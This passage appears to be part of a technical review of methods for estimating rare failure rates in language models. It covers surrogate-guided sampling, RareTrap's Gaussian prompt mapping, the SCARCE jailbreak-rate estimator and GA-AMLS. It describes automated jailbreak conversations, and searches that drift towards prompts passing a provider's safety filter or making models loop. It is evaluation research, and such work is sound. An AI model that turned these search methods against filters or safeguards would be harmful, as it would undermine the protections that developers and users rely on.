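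*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) reserves a slowly shrinking share of queries for inputs from the original distribution, to find failure regions that the surrogate has missed. In one test, the five starting points missed three of the four failure regions, but the algorithm had found all four by the 45th query. That test function was smooth, so the surrogate could help with the search. If a failure region has a probability of 10⁻⁵ and nearby inputs give no sign of it, these queries will hit it about once in 100,000 attempts.

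### Distances between prompts

The distance between two inputs for a beam is a difference in load or thickness, but someone has to choose how to measure distance between prompts. That choice determines which prompts the surrogate treats as likely to give similar results. One option is to convert each prompt to an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and measure the distance between the lists. Another is to use a string kernel, a covariance function that counts the substrings two prompts share.

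Substring overlap and embedding distance can disagree about which prompts are close. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a python?" share most of their substrings, though one is about software and the other about a snake. "How do I stop a running script?" shares fewer with the first question but means nearly the same, so an embedding would probably put those two close together. With either measure, the surrogate also relies on nearby prompts getting similar scores from the model under test. A jailbreak can preserve the meaning of a request and completely change the answer, and only experiments can show how often small edits do this. Evaluators with access to the model's activations could also use those to measure distance.

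Embeddings also have far more dimensions than the engineering examples. The rule of five starting queries per input variable gave 10 queries for the two-input test function. For an embedding of 768 numbers, a common size, the same rule would require 3,840 queries before the first level. Helal and Elvira list the need for extensive training data in high dimensions as one of the main limitations of surrogates.

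Researchers first used Gaussian processes on text embeddings to search for failures. In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) fitted one to sentence embeddings, with a separate length scale for each dimension. A classifier scored the offensiveness of the chatbot's replies from −1 to 1. The algorithm chose prompts by expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a candidate would exceed a reference score, counting any shortfall as zero. A penalty for resembling earlier finds kept the failures diverse.

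With 20,000 queries to the chatbot BlenderBot-3B and a pool of a million machine-written prompts, prompts chosen at random produced offensive replies 0.8% of the time, and prompts chosen using a Gaussian process did so 10.3% of the time. A version that also replaced words in the prompts reached 39.1%. Only the 0.8% estimates a failure rate, because the other two figures come from searches that favored prompts likely to fail and did not weight the results to correct for this.

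The thirteenfold gain shows that distances between embeddings carried useful information about the score. But a search succeeds if failures are predictable in some neighbourhoods, while an estimate also requires few unsuspected failures elsewhere. In another prompt pool, the embeddings helped less than a simpler signal. Using the embeddings alone gave 11.4%, while picking the prompts that were themselves most offensive gave 41.5%. Lee and colleagues got 52.5% by giving the Gaussian process both kinds of information.

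Later work has continued the search, as in *Chatter Attack* (2026), which uses a Gaussian process over token embeddings, but some of it also produces estimates. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025), small language models serve as surrogates that choose which test cases deserve a label, and weights correct for the uneven choice. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) has the same aim and tests its method with 100 labels. Both estimate the average error over a fixed pool of test cases. If failures occur once in 100,000 prompts, a pool of a few thousand will usually contain none. (The term "surrogate" has another use in this field, for a small language model that defines the distribution of prompts.)

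*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also uses a Gaussian process as the surrogate, and estimates a model's average error rate by averaging the surrogate's predictions over a benchmark. The paper compares ways of deciding which questions are alike. One uses embeddings of the questions. Another uses other models' results instead of the wording. If the same models tend to fail two questions, the surrogate predicts similar results for the new model on both.

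When 1% of each benchmark was labeled for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the version based on other models' results had a smaller error than random sampling on all nine benchmarks, while the version with unmodified embeddings had a larger error on seven. On StrategyQA, a set of reasoning questions, the errors were 1.1 percentage points for other models' results, 6.2 for random sampling and 12.8 for embeddings. The comparison is noisy, since embeddings beat random sampling on six of nine benchmarks in a harder setting with no earlier results on the benchmark. Still, distance in meaning did not reliably predict failure, even for ordinary mistakes.

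Huang and colleagues report that their method needs 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing ones to come within one percentage point of the true error rate. This is little evidence that it works for rare failures, because if the true rate is 10⁻⁵, an estimate of zero is already within one percentage point. The error also grew by as much as a hundredfold when they built the surrogate from records of models that behave differently from the one under test.

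### Checking the surrogate against the real model

One safeguard is to let the surrogate reject local moves but never accept them. J. Andrés Christen and Colin Fox proposed this in 2005 as delayed acceptance, and *Randomized Reduced Forward Models for Efficient Metropolis–Hastings MCMC* (2020) describes it as allowing almost any approximation in the first step. For a subset simulation move from x to x′ that already preserves the original distribution, it works like this:

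1. Continue with probability min(1, g(x′)/g(x)), where g is the surrogate's passing probability. Otherwise stay at x, without a query.
2. Query the real model at x′. If the score is below the threshold, stay at x. If it is above, accept x′ with probability min(1, g(x)/g(x′)).

The first step favours inputs with high surrogate scores, and the second corrects for that bias, so the chain still converges to the right distribution. The surrogate can be a Gaussian process, as in *Accelerating delayed-acceptance Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms* (2018).

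The saving is modest because every accepted move still needs a query. Suppose 30% of candidates stay in the level and the surrogate predicts perfectly which ones. Each later level then takes 270 queries instead of 900, and the worked example falls from 4,600 queries to 2,080. This is a bit more than a twofold saving, compared with a thousandfold saving when the surrogate is used for every move. An imperfect surrogate saves less. *Accelerating Metropolis-Hastings algorithms by Delayed Acceptance* (2015) notes that the extra step always lowers the acceptance rate, so the method helps only if the approximation is good enough.

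Delayed acceptance is much better at removing false alarms than at finding missed failures. If the surrogate wrongly gives a region a passing probability near zero, the first step almost never accepts a sample there. In the one-dimensional example, the predicted probability of failure at x = 0.5 is below 10⁻³⁰⁰. The long-run guarantee still holds, but no practical run is long enough to benefit from it. *Accelerating sequential Monte Carlo with surrogate likelihoods* (2020) presents a modified version that guards against surrogates that cover the tails of the distribution badly.

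The other safeguard is to correct the final estimate. Renganathan and Booth use an exact identity, which in its simplest form is

failure rate = share the surrogate flags + share of failures it misses − share of false alarms,

with all three shares taken over the original distribution. Cheap evaluations can measure the first term as precisely as anyone likes. Only real queries can measure the other two.

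Suppose the true failure rate is 10⁻⁵, and the surrogate raises no false alarms but misses regions that hold 30% of the failure probability. After 10 million surrogate evaluations, it will have flagged about 70 cases, for an estimate of 7 × 10⁻⁶ with a random error of 12%. After a billion, the random error will fall to 1.2%, but the estimate will still be about 30% too low, because more surrogate evaluations don't correct for the missed regions.

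A random sample of real queries removes this bias on average, but a small sample will rarely reveal it. The missed failures have a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁶, so a sample of 10,000 real queries contains 0.03 of them on average. About 97% of such samples contain none and leave the estimate at 7 × 10⁻⁶. If the surrogate misses a share m of the failure probability p, reducing the error from the correction to 10% of p takes about 100m/p real queries. Here m is 0.3, so the correction takes 3 million queries, compared with 10 million for plain sampling. If the surrogate missed only 1%, the correction would take 100,000.

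For common failures, a small sample is enough, and evaluators already use the same kind of correction. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes how to combine many verdicts from an automated judge with a few human labels, using the difference between the two on cases that have both. When failures are rare, a small sample usually contains none. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) estimates rates as low as a few in 100,000. When its labels were used for direct sampling instead, most of the test cases showed no failures.

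Renganathan and Booth make the correction with fewer queries by concentrating the real queries where the surrogate predicts failures and reweighting the results. This works well when the surrogate's mistakes are near the failure region it predicts. If the surrogate misses a failure region entirely, only the exploratory share of the queries goes there, so finding it takes more queries than plain sampling would.

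## The view that prompts can be drawn from a continuous space

Eshra and colleagues avoid having to measure distances between prompts. Their method, RareTrap, draws 200 standard normal numbers and turns them into a prompt by a fixed rule. Subset simulation makes its local moves on these numbers, as it would on the loads and material strengths of a building, and each new list gives a new prompt to test.

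### Why the distribution comes first

A failure rate is defined only relative to a distribution of prompts, and Wu and Hilton require that distribution to be formally specified. Engineers can take the distribution of wind speeds from weather records. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is a log of real conversations, like the one Williams and colleagues used. Only the developer has such a log, so outsiders have to use public collections such as WildChat, which holds ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had three newer models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations.

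A log is also a fixed list of prompts, so it provides no way to generate a new prompt near an existing one, which the local moves of subset simulation require.

A Gaussian source provides both the distribution to sample from and the steps for moving through it, since Au and Beck's moves already work on normally distributed numbers. Anyone with the same fixed rule for turning those numbers into prompts can draw from the same distribution of prompts and send them to any model, including one available only through a company's servers. RareTrap needs only the text of the response, not activations, token probabilities or examples of earlier failures. Two companies could run the same test on their models without sharing user data with each other.

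Researchers had already searched for useful prompts using short lists of numbers, or vectors. A prompt of a few dozen tokens, with more than a thousand numbers in each embedding, takes tens of thousands of numbers to describe, so *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service* (2022) optimised a much shorter vector and expanded it with a random matrix. *InstructZero* (2023) gave the expanded vector to an open model, which turned it into a written instruction for the model under test. RareTrap keeps the short vector but treats it as a random variable with a known distribution.

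The evidence on whether a short vector is enough is mixed. *Projection-Free Evolution Strategies for Continuous Prompt Search* (2026) reports that random prompts lie near a low-dimensional surface in embedding space, which supports using a short vector, but also that random projections fail to capture the promising regions. A search that uses such a projection would therefore miss some good prompts, and a probability estimate would count any failure outside the projection's reach as having zero probability.

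### From 200 numbers to a prompt

RareTrap takes its geometry from the token embeddings of a language model, usually the small open model Qwen3-0.6B. Eshra and colleagues call it the surrogate, but "embedding model" is a clearer name. A single query works like this:

1. Draw a vector z of 200 independent standard normal numbers.
2. For each of 40 slots in the prompt, calculate a point in embedding space, e = μ + C^(1/2) Q R z.
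3. In each slot, choose the token whose embedding is nearest to that point.
4. Convert the 40 tokens to text, send the text to the model under test, and score the response.

Here μ is the average token embedding. C is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, and its square root stretches the points in the directions in which real embeddings vary most. Q places the 200 numbers in the larger embedding space. R is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) that differs for each slot, so that the 40 slots don't all contain the same token. The method draws Q and the rotations at random once and then keeps them fixed, so the same z always gives the same prompt.

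Choosing the nearest token cuts the space of z into regions. Token k beats token j when

‖e − v_k‖² ≤ ‖e − v_j‖²,

where v_k and v_j are their embeddings. The term ‖e‖² appears on both sides and cancels. What remains is linear in e, and therefore in z, so the boundary between two tokens is flat. Together, these boundaries divide the 200-dimensional space into flat-sided regions, and every z inside a region gives the same 40 tokens.

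An example with one number, z, and two token slots shows what happens to the probabilities. Let the vocabulary be three tokens, A, B and C, with embeddings −1, 0 and 2. The first slot takes the token whose embedding is nearest to z, and the second takes the one nearest to −z. As z increases, the first slot changes from A to B at z = −0.5 and from B to C at z = 1, and the second changes from C to B at z = −1 and from B to A at z = 0.5.

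| z | Prompt | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| below −1 | A C | 16% |
| −1 to −0.5 | A B | 15% |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | B B | 38% |
| 0.5 to 1 | B A | 15% |
| above 1 | C A | 16% |

If the model under test fails only on "C A", its failure rate is the probability that z is above 1, which is 16%. Four of the nine possible prompts, including "C C", have no region, so they never occur. The real mapping can also leave out prompts.

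In the full version, the probability of a prompt is the probability that z falls in its region. If several token sequences spell the same text, their probabilities add up. The failure rate is the total probability of the regions whose prompts make the model fail. So the failure rate over the continuous numbers exactly equals the rate over prompts, even though text is discrete. Under greedy decoding, the score is constant within a region and jumps at its edges, which subset simulation allows. The mapping does not guarantee that prompts in neighbouring regions lead to similar behaviour.

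### Responses that do not stop

Eshra and colleagues tested two behaviours that waste computing power. The first, over-generation, is a response of at least 20,000 tokens, and the score is the length of the response. The second is degenerate repetition. Its score is

1 − D₂D₃D₄,

where Dₙ is the share of n-token sequences in the response that are distinct. A failure is a score of at least 0.99. For example, a response in which only a fifth of the pairs, triples and quadruples are distinct scores 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992.

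The experiments tested both behaviours on ten open-weight models. Eight of the models received prompts based on their own embeddings and prompts based on those of Qwen3-0.6B. The other two, which are newer, received prompts based on the embeddings of Qwen3-0.6B and of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Across the two behaviours, this gives 40 cases, all with greedy decoding.

Each case began with 200 plain samples. If at least 20 of them failed, the run stopped there, with a relative error of at most about 21%. This happened in 16 of the 40 cases. The other 24 went on to subset simulation with 1,000 samples per level and took between 1,900 and 3,700 queries, and all of them reached failures. In one of these runs, on GPT-OSS-20B, the median response length grew from 323 tokens among the initial samples to 3,240 among newly accepted samples at the next stage.

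With the shared Qwen3-0.6B prompts, over-generation rates ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. In four of the cases, raising the threshold to between 32,768 and 100,000 tokens changed the estimates by less than a factor of two, because a response that fails to stop tends to run to whatever limit the tester sets.

Some of these high rates are largely due to greedy decoding. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave competition mathematics problems to open reasoning models, including Phi-4-reasoning. All of the models looped with little or no randomness in decoding, and they looped less as randomness increased. Most providers recommend enough randomness to prevent looping. In a follow-up to RareTrap, *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues (2026)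 also ran Phi-4-reasoning, with random decoding and shorter prompts, and at most 3% of its responses reached even 4,096 tokens. The 100% figure is therefore a poor guide to how the model behaves at ordinary settings.

Eshra and colleagues also measured over-generation in two commercial models, using the Qwen3-0.6B prompts.

| Model and reasoning effort | Threshold | Estimated rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
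| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 6,000 tokens | 2.33 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 20,000 tokens | 3.35 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,700 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 20,000 tokens | 1.31 × 10⁻² | 1,900 |

The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is slightly higher at the higher threshold, but the reasoning effort also changed, so comparing the two rates does not isolate the effect of the threshold. In nearly all the GPT-5.4 responses that reached the limit, hidden reasoning used the whole budget, so the user would have seen no text.

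These models used their providers' default decoding, which is random. The estimates are still valid if every sample kept its original response, but they are rates over both prompts and decoding, unlike the rates for the open-weight models.

Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with plain sampling in four configurations, two for each behaviour, and ran it five times in each. In all four, the average of the five estimates fell within the 95% confidence interval from plain sampling, as did most of the individual estimates. This is good evidence that the algorithm works for fairly common failures under its own prompt distribution. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in that comparison. Their lowest estimate is 2.33 × 10⁻⁴, so they have not yet tried the method on the much rarer failures for which subset simulation should help most. They also note that ties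 in the score can bias the estimates and that their program does not correct for this.

### What the prompts look like

A typical RareTrap prompt is a string of about 40 characters that mixes Korean, Arabic, Chinese and other scripts and makes no request. The mapping chooses each token independently of the ones beside it and uses the same token probabilities in every position, so it doesn't represent grammar or word order.

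The prompts are stranger still because the points lie close to the average embedding. Their mean squared distance from it is only D/E times that of the real tokens, where D is 200 and E is the length of an embedding. For embeddings of 4,096 numbers, that is about 5%. According to Al-Lawati and colleagues, this produces prompts made almost entirely of rare single-character tokens. Multiplying the points' distances from the average by √(E/D) would match the spread of the real tokens. This would change how probable each prompt is, but not which prompts are possible. Eshra and colleagues leave the choice of scale to future work.

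Al-Lawati and colleagues measured how unusual the prompts are with character-level perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next character under a language model. Ordinary text scores low. Under Llama-3.1-8B, the median perplexity was 1.9 for real user prompts and 38,000 for the RareTrap prompts that caused over-generation. A filter set to flag 1% of real prompts flagged all of the RareTrap prompts.

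The responses show models failing to deal with nonsense. One from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B contains the words "I'm confused" and "I think I need to stop here", then continues for almost 18,000 more tokens. In another, Qwen3.5-9B drafts a polite request for clarification, labels it final, and keeps revising it until the limit. An operator would want to know about these defects because they cost money. The content is harmless, though, and the experiments do not show that the method could measure how often a model gives dangerous instructions. A request for such instructions needs the right words in a sensible order, which this mapping would almost never produce. A model could therefore have a failure rate near zero on these prompts and still answer ordinary dangerous questions.

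For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter, which is separate from the model, blocked 73% of the reference prompts. By the fourth level the blocked share had fallen to about 30%, as the run moved towards prompts that passed the filter. The estimated rate therefore describes the model and filter together, and changing the filter could change the rate even if the model stayed the same.

### How the mapping changes the rate

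Changing the embedding model can change the estimate far more than sampling error does. For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the over-generation rate was 54.5% with prompts from its own embeddings and 0.93% with prompts from Qwen3-0.6B, a 59-fold difference. For Qwen3.8-27B, the repetition rate was 5.0% with one external embedding model and 0.088% with the other. Eshra and colleagues describe the shifts as up to two orders of magnitude. Neither a model's own embeddings nor external ones consistently give the higher rate.

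Other details of the mapping also affect response length. Eshra and colleagues fed the same 100 vectors to their version of the mapping and to a simpler random projection that does not use the average or covariance of the embeddings. For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the median response reached the 20,003-token limit with their version and was 592 tokens long with the simpler one. For OLMo-3-7B, their version gave the shorter median response, at 70 tokens compared with 125.

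With the Qwen3-0.6B embeddings, lengthening the prompt from 20 slots to 80 lowered Qwen3-14B's over-generation rate from 1.0% to 0.086%. With Qwen3-14B's own embeddings and 40 slots, increasing the number of dimensions from 200 to 400 raised the rate from 0.33% to 1.3%. With 100 dimensions, the run had not produced an estimate after 5,500 queries. Eshra and colleagues advise keeping the prompt length and the number of dimensions fixed when comparing models.

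Proponents of this view reply that the rate depends on the embedding model as well as the language model. Changing the embedding model changes the distribution of prompts, so the two estimates measure different quantities and do not contradict each other. Proponents present the numbers as controlled reference measures, not as estimates of how often users will meet the behaviour. In their view, a shared embedding model gives everyone the same test, and a well-aligned model should keep severe behaviour rare under every such test.

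This is a sound reply to the charge that the estimates are inconsistent. It also fits some practical uses, such as repairing a model and rerunning the same test to see whether the rate has fallen. Eshra and colleagues suggest using the failing prompts as training data for the repair, but have not tried it. Although a high rate on one distribution is a reason to investigate, a low rate is little evidence about other distributions.

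The argument is weaker for ranking models, because the ranking can depend on which common test the evaluator chooses. On the repetition test, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B had similar rates with the Qwen3-0.6B prompts, 5.7% and 5.0%. With the Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct prompts, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning's rate was seven times Qwen3.8-27B's. Approaches based on ordinary prompts can have a similar problem, and Jones and colleagues warn that their forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of evaluation set.

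### More natural prompts from the same kind of source

Al-Lawati and colleagues kept the Gaussian numbers and subset simulation but replaced the mapping with Cola-DLM, a diffusion language model, which learns to turn random noise into text step by step. With fixed settings and greedy decoding, the same noise always gives the same text, so the noise can replace z. The vector has 752 numbers instead of 200, with 16 for each of 47 tokens.

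The new prompts are in broken but recognisable English. Their character-level perplexity is between 3 and 5. The filter that flagged all the old failing prompts flagged 68% of the new ones. The table compares over-generation rates at 20,000 tokens for prompts from three sources. The last column gives the median of three runs.

| Model | Own embeddings | Qwen3-0.6B embeddings | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
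| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 38.5% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 35.0% | 16.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% | 11.5% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 54.5% | 0.93% | 0.039% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 1.9% | 9.0% | 0.21% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.39% | 1.6% | at most 0.001% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% | 0.20% |
| GPT-5.4 | not tested | 1.3% | 0.46% |
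| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | not tested | 0.034% | 0.37% |

The more natural prompts gave lower rates than the Qwen3-0.6B prompts for five models, rates within a factor of two for three, and higher rates for two, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose rate was eleven times as high. Strange prompts can therefore understate the problem as well as exaggerate it.

The comparison between the two commercial models also changed. GPT-5.4 appeared about 40 times as likely as Claude Sonnet 4.6 to over-generate on the old prompts, but the two models were within a factor of 1.6 of each other on the new prompts, which were more natural text.

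Each of the older figures comes from a single run and rests on fewer distinct failures than the sample size suggests. GPT-5.4's rate of 1.31 × 10⁻² after one threshold corresponds to 131 failures among 1,000 samples, but only 33 of its responses in the released data reached 20,000 tokens. The rest are repeats from rejected moves. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 57 responses account for about 335 counted failures. The 40-fold gap is therefore less precise than it looks, although only a very large error would remove it.

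None of the three runs on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct found a failure, but the bound of 0.001% holds only if the levels were leading towards any failures that exist. The first 1,000 samples of each run are independent, so these 3,000 prompts can bound the rate without that assumption. They put it below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, still far less than the 1.6% measured with the Qwen3-0.6B prompts.

Al-Lawati and colleagues used only one diffusion model and did not prompt it for any particular kind of text, so it produced generic text rather than typical user requests. They acknowledge that their estimates describe this text, not real traffic. A diffusion model trained on user conversations would produce prompts closer to ordinary use, but the estimated rates of harmful output would still depend on which conversations were used.

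## The view that a model's internal activations supply the continuous space

RareTrap and its successor take their continuous numbers from outside the model under test. Other researchers look for them in a network's activations. A weighted sum of the numbers in an activation often shows whether the text is harmful. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses activations only to group partial outputs, but it cites evidence that activations can predict a response's safety from its first tokens.

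If this view is right, activations could help subset simulation in two ways. A score computed from activations can separate samples that a yes-or-no judge would leave tied. Local moves can also change an activation by an arbitrarily small amount, which isn't possible with a word. The SCARCE method uses activations for the score, and GA-AMLS uses them for both the score and the local moves.

### A ruler for closeness to failure

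Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, object that subset simulation depends on a score that an expert has to design. An engineer can measure how far a roof moves, but nobody has a formula for how close a conversation is to a jailbreak. SCARCE learns the score from labelled examples:

1. An encoder turns each case into a list of numbers, z. It can be any network that puts known failures and normal cases in different regions.
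2. A "ruler" gives each z a score that should rise with closeness to the known failures.
3. Subset simulation runs on these scores, with each threshold set so that about 10% of the samples pass.
4. If high scores and failures do not coincide, a calibration factor converts the probability of a high score into the probability of a failure.

The simplest ruler measures how far a case lies along the line from the average normal case, μ_g, to the average failure, μ_b:

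G(z) = (z − o) · (μ_b − μ_g)/‖μ_b − μ_g‖,

where o is a fixed starting point. Other rulers measure the distance to the cluster of failures, or the position along the direction in which the data vary most (the first principal component).

Using this score also changes what the run estimates. The last level is now the set of cases that score above a final threshold, which matches the set of failures only if the score perfectly separates failures from other cases.

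### The test on handwritten digits

Wang and colleagues first estimated how often a small random change to an image of a handwritten digit makes a classifier mislabel the digit. They trained an encoder to separate failures from normal cases, screened 13 distance measures on 50 images, and tried the best five on 100 others. For comparison, they used plain sampling to test a million random changes to each image and found an average failure rate of 4.03 × 10⁻³.

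With the five rulers, the average estimate was between 4.02 and 4.03 × 10⁻³. Standard subset simulation gave 9.64 × 10⁻³, and its mean absolute error was 400 to 500 times as large. That ratio reflects problems with the baseline more than the accuracy of SCARCE. Subset simulation has only a small bias in large runs, so an average 2.4 times too high suggests a faulty set-up. Wang and colleagues attribute the error to a threshold, taken from an earlier study, that counts too many cases as failures and produced false alarms on 70 of the 100 images.

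The test also shows little saving over plain sampling. SCARCE used between 661,000 and 715,000 queries per image. At a failure rate of 0.4%, plain sampling with 667,000 queries has a relative error of about 2%. The experiment shows that a learned score can give accurate estimates for images, but at a failure rate where plain sampling also works.

### The test on jailbreaks

For language models, Wang and colleagues imagine a population of users in which a fraction η are attackers and the rest make ordinary requests. An automated attacker held 20-turn conversations with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rewording its request as it went. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model trained to label conversations as safe or unsafe, judged the replies. A reply counted as a jailbreak if Llama-Guard-3-8B gave "unsafe" a probability above 0.8. The data contain 40,320 records from 988 harmful requests and 1,028 harmless ones.

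The activations come from the judge, not the model under test. Wang and colleagues averaged the judge's last-layer activations over each reply, which gives 4,096 numbers, and compressed these to 64. Eshra and colleagues class SCARCE as a method that needs a model's internals, which are unavailable for most commercial models. In this version, though, an evaluator could run an open judge on a closed model's replies.

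At a given turn, between 5% and 25% of the attacks succeeded. The reference failure rate is this share multiplied by η, so if one user in a thousand is an attacker, the rate is between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. The table compares SCARCE's estimates with these reference rates for five turns and four values of η from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹.

| Ruler | Mean difference from the reference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
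| First principal component | 2.6% | 12% |
| Line between the two averages | 2.8% | 12% |
| Fisher discriminant | 17% | 124% |
| Distance to the failure cluster (Mahalanobis) | 57% | 96% |
| Logistic regression | 115% | 1,994% |
| Line between the averages, rotated by 90° | 3,996% | 22,510% |

The rotated line, last in this table, was the most accurate ruler on the digits, where the Mahalanobis distance was also among the best five. The Mahalanobis distance failed here because 56 of the 64 dimensions contained little but noise, which this kind of distance magnifies. Its estimates stayed at about 0.7 times the reference even when the number of samples increased from 20,000 to 500,000.

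An evaluator therefore needs a way to choose a scoring function without knowing the true failure rate. Wang and colleagues suggest a statistic that measures how far the scores of normal cases spread towards those of failures. The first principal component ranked highest on this statistic, and the statistic's correlation with accuracy was 0.83. However, because only six kinds of scoring function were compared, the bootstrap interval for the correlation runs from 0 to 1.

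### What the calibration factor contributes

The 2.6% figure is surprisingly small, given that the references come from finite samples and their bootstrap intervals extend 27.9% on either side on average. A separate measurement of the same rate would not normally agree so closely with such uncertain references, and the calibration factor explains why this one does.

Let T be the set of jailbreaks and A the set of replies that score above the final threshold. SCARCE estimates P(A) and multiplies it by precision/recall. Precision is the share of A that are jailbreaks, and recall is the share of jailbreaks that are in A. Therefore

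precision/recall = [P(T and A)/P(A)] / [P(T and A)/P(T)] = P(T)/P(A).

The overlap between jailbreaks and high scores cancels, leaving the failure rate in the labelled data divided by the share of that data above the threshold.

Suppose 1,000 labelled attacks include 100 jailbreaks, and 40 of the 1,000 replies score above the threshold, 30 of them jailbreaks. Precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.3, so the factor is 0.75/0.3 = 2.5, which equals the number of jailbreaks divided by the number of replies above the threshold (100/40). If subset simulation then estimates P(A) as 4.1% when it is really 4%, the final estimate is 10.25% instead of 10%. This relative error of 2.5% measures how accurately the run estimated the share of replies above the threshold. It is not independent evidence about the jailbreak rate, because the factor already includes that rate.

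A score unrelated to jailbreaking would also pass this test. Suppose the score were 1 for replies with an even number of words and 0 for the rest. About 500 replies would score 1, including about 50 jailbreaks. The factor would be 0.2, and the estimate would again be 10%.

The ruler matters once harmless users join the population, because it has to keep their replies below the threshold. Wang and colleagues derive the resulting relative bias:

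((1 − η)/η) × (share of harmless replies above the threshold)/(share of attack replies above the threshold).

With η = 10⁻³, the first term is 999. In the example, where 4% of attack replies pass, the estimate doubles if one harmless reply in 25,000 also passes. The data contain 20,560 records from harmless requests. Even if none of them passed, the true share could be as high as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ under the 3/n rule, which would make the estimate 4.6 times the true value. The good results for the first two rulers show that they kept this corpus's harmless replies below the threshold, but real traffic is far more varied than 1,028 requests.

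The second corpus, built with a different style of attack, is a better test because the factor could be taken from the first corpus. The jailbreak rate in the second corpus was 7.6%, so the target with η = 10⁻³ was 7.6 × 10⁻⁵. With the factor from the first corpus, SCARCE estimated 4.38 × 10⁻⁵, about 42% too low. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the factor from labelled data in the second corpus, the error fell to 2.93%. The first result is more informative, because those labels already give the 7.6% rate. An error of 42% is tolerable for a rare event, and a run at η = 10⁻⁴ with ten times as many samples had about the same error. But the error shows that a change of attack style alone is enough to make the calibration inaccurate.

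The experiment also doesn't test the hardest part of the problem, which is finding failures that are rare even among attacks. Its failures are rare only because η is small. The attacks succeed often enough for plain sampling, and anyone with the labels could count the jailbreaks and multiply by η. One reported run took 289 milliseconds, far too little time to collect thousands of new replies from an 8-billion-parameter model, so it must have used activations computed beforehand. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 attacks, an evaluator would first need enough examples to measure precision and recall, and finding them by plain sampling would take millions of queries.

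### A guarantee in one direction

SCARCE comes with a mathematical guarantee that holds even if the evaluator stops the run early. Let P̂ be the running estimate at some level, and let P be the true probability of reaching that level, given the thresholds that this run happened to choose. Wang and colleagues call P the path-wise probability. If the estimated share at each level is not too high on average, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

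P̂ ≤ P/δ at every level.

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, so the estimate is at most 20 times the path-wise probability. Equivalently, P ≥ δP̂, so if the estimate is 10⁻⁵, the path-wise probability is at least 5 × 10⁻⁷.

This is a lower bound on the rate, while a safety evaluator usually needs an upper bound. The formula places no limit on how far the estimate can fall below the true rate, so a program that always returned zero would satisfy it. A run on Breitung's example that misses the main failure region and reports a hundredth of the true rate would also satisfy it. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues describe the reported probability as a statistically valid upper bound, but that does not follow from the theorem.

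The condition is also harder to meet than it sounds. At every level except the last, the estimated share is 10% by construction, so the condition requires the true share above the threshold to be at least 10%. A threshold taken from a random sample will be slightly too high about as often as too low. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theory does not settle the direction of the error, but report that the condition held in their experiments. With 20,000 independent samples, the typical deviation is about 2% per level, which is trivial compared with a factor of 20. The deviation could be much larger if the local moves explore badly.

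### Making local moves on activations

SCARCE uses activations only to score cases that already exist as text. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, sample new activations directly, using a method called Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). They tested it on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, in which the prompts are strings of independently drawn tokens and a "failure" means that the model picks one particular token next.

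In this setting, the final layer contains everything that matters. A fixed calculation turns its activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary, called a logit, and under greedy decoding the model picks the token with the highest logit. Whether the rare token wins is therefore a function of 512 real numbers. GA-AMLS estimates its probability as follows:

1. Run 65,536 random prompts through the model and record the final activation a for each.
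2. Whiten the activations: subtract the average and rescale, so that the 512 coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Call the result u.
3. Assume that each coordinate of u independently follows a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom. This is a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal one.
4. Score each activation by the margin s(u) = (logit of the target token) − (highest logit of any other token). A score of zero or more is a failure.
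5. Start with 2,000 of the recorded activations. Set a threshold that 40% of them pass, copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again, make 900 local moves from each, and repeat until the threshold reaches zero.

The estimate is the product of the shares of samples that passed each threshold. Estimating a rate of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 thresholds. The margin is close to an ideal score for splitting because it is a real number and ties are practically impossible.

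Each local move proposes

u′ = u + h∇log π(u) + √(2h)·ξ,

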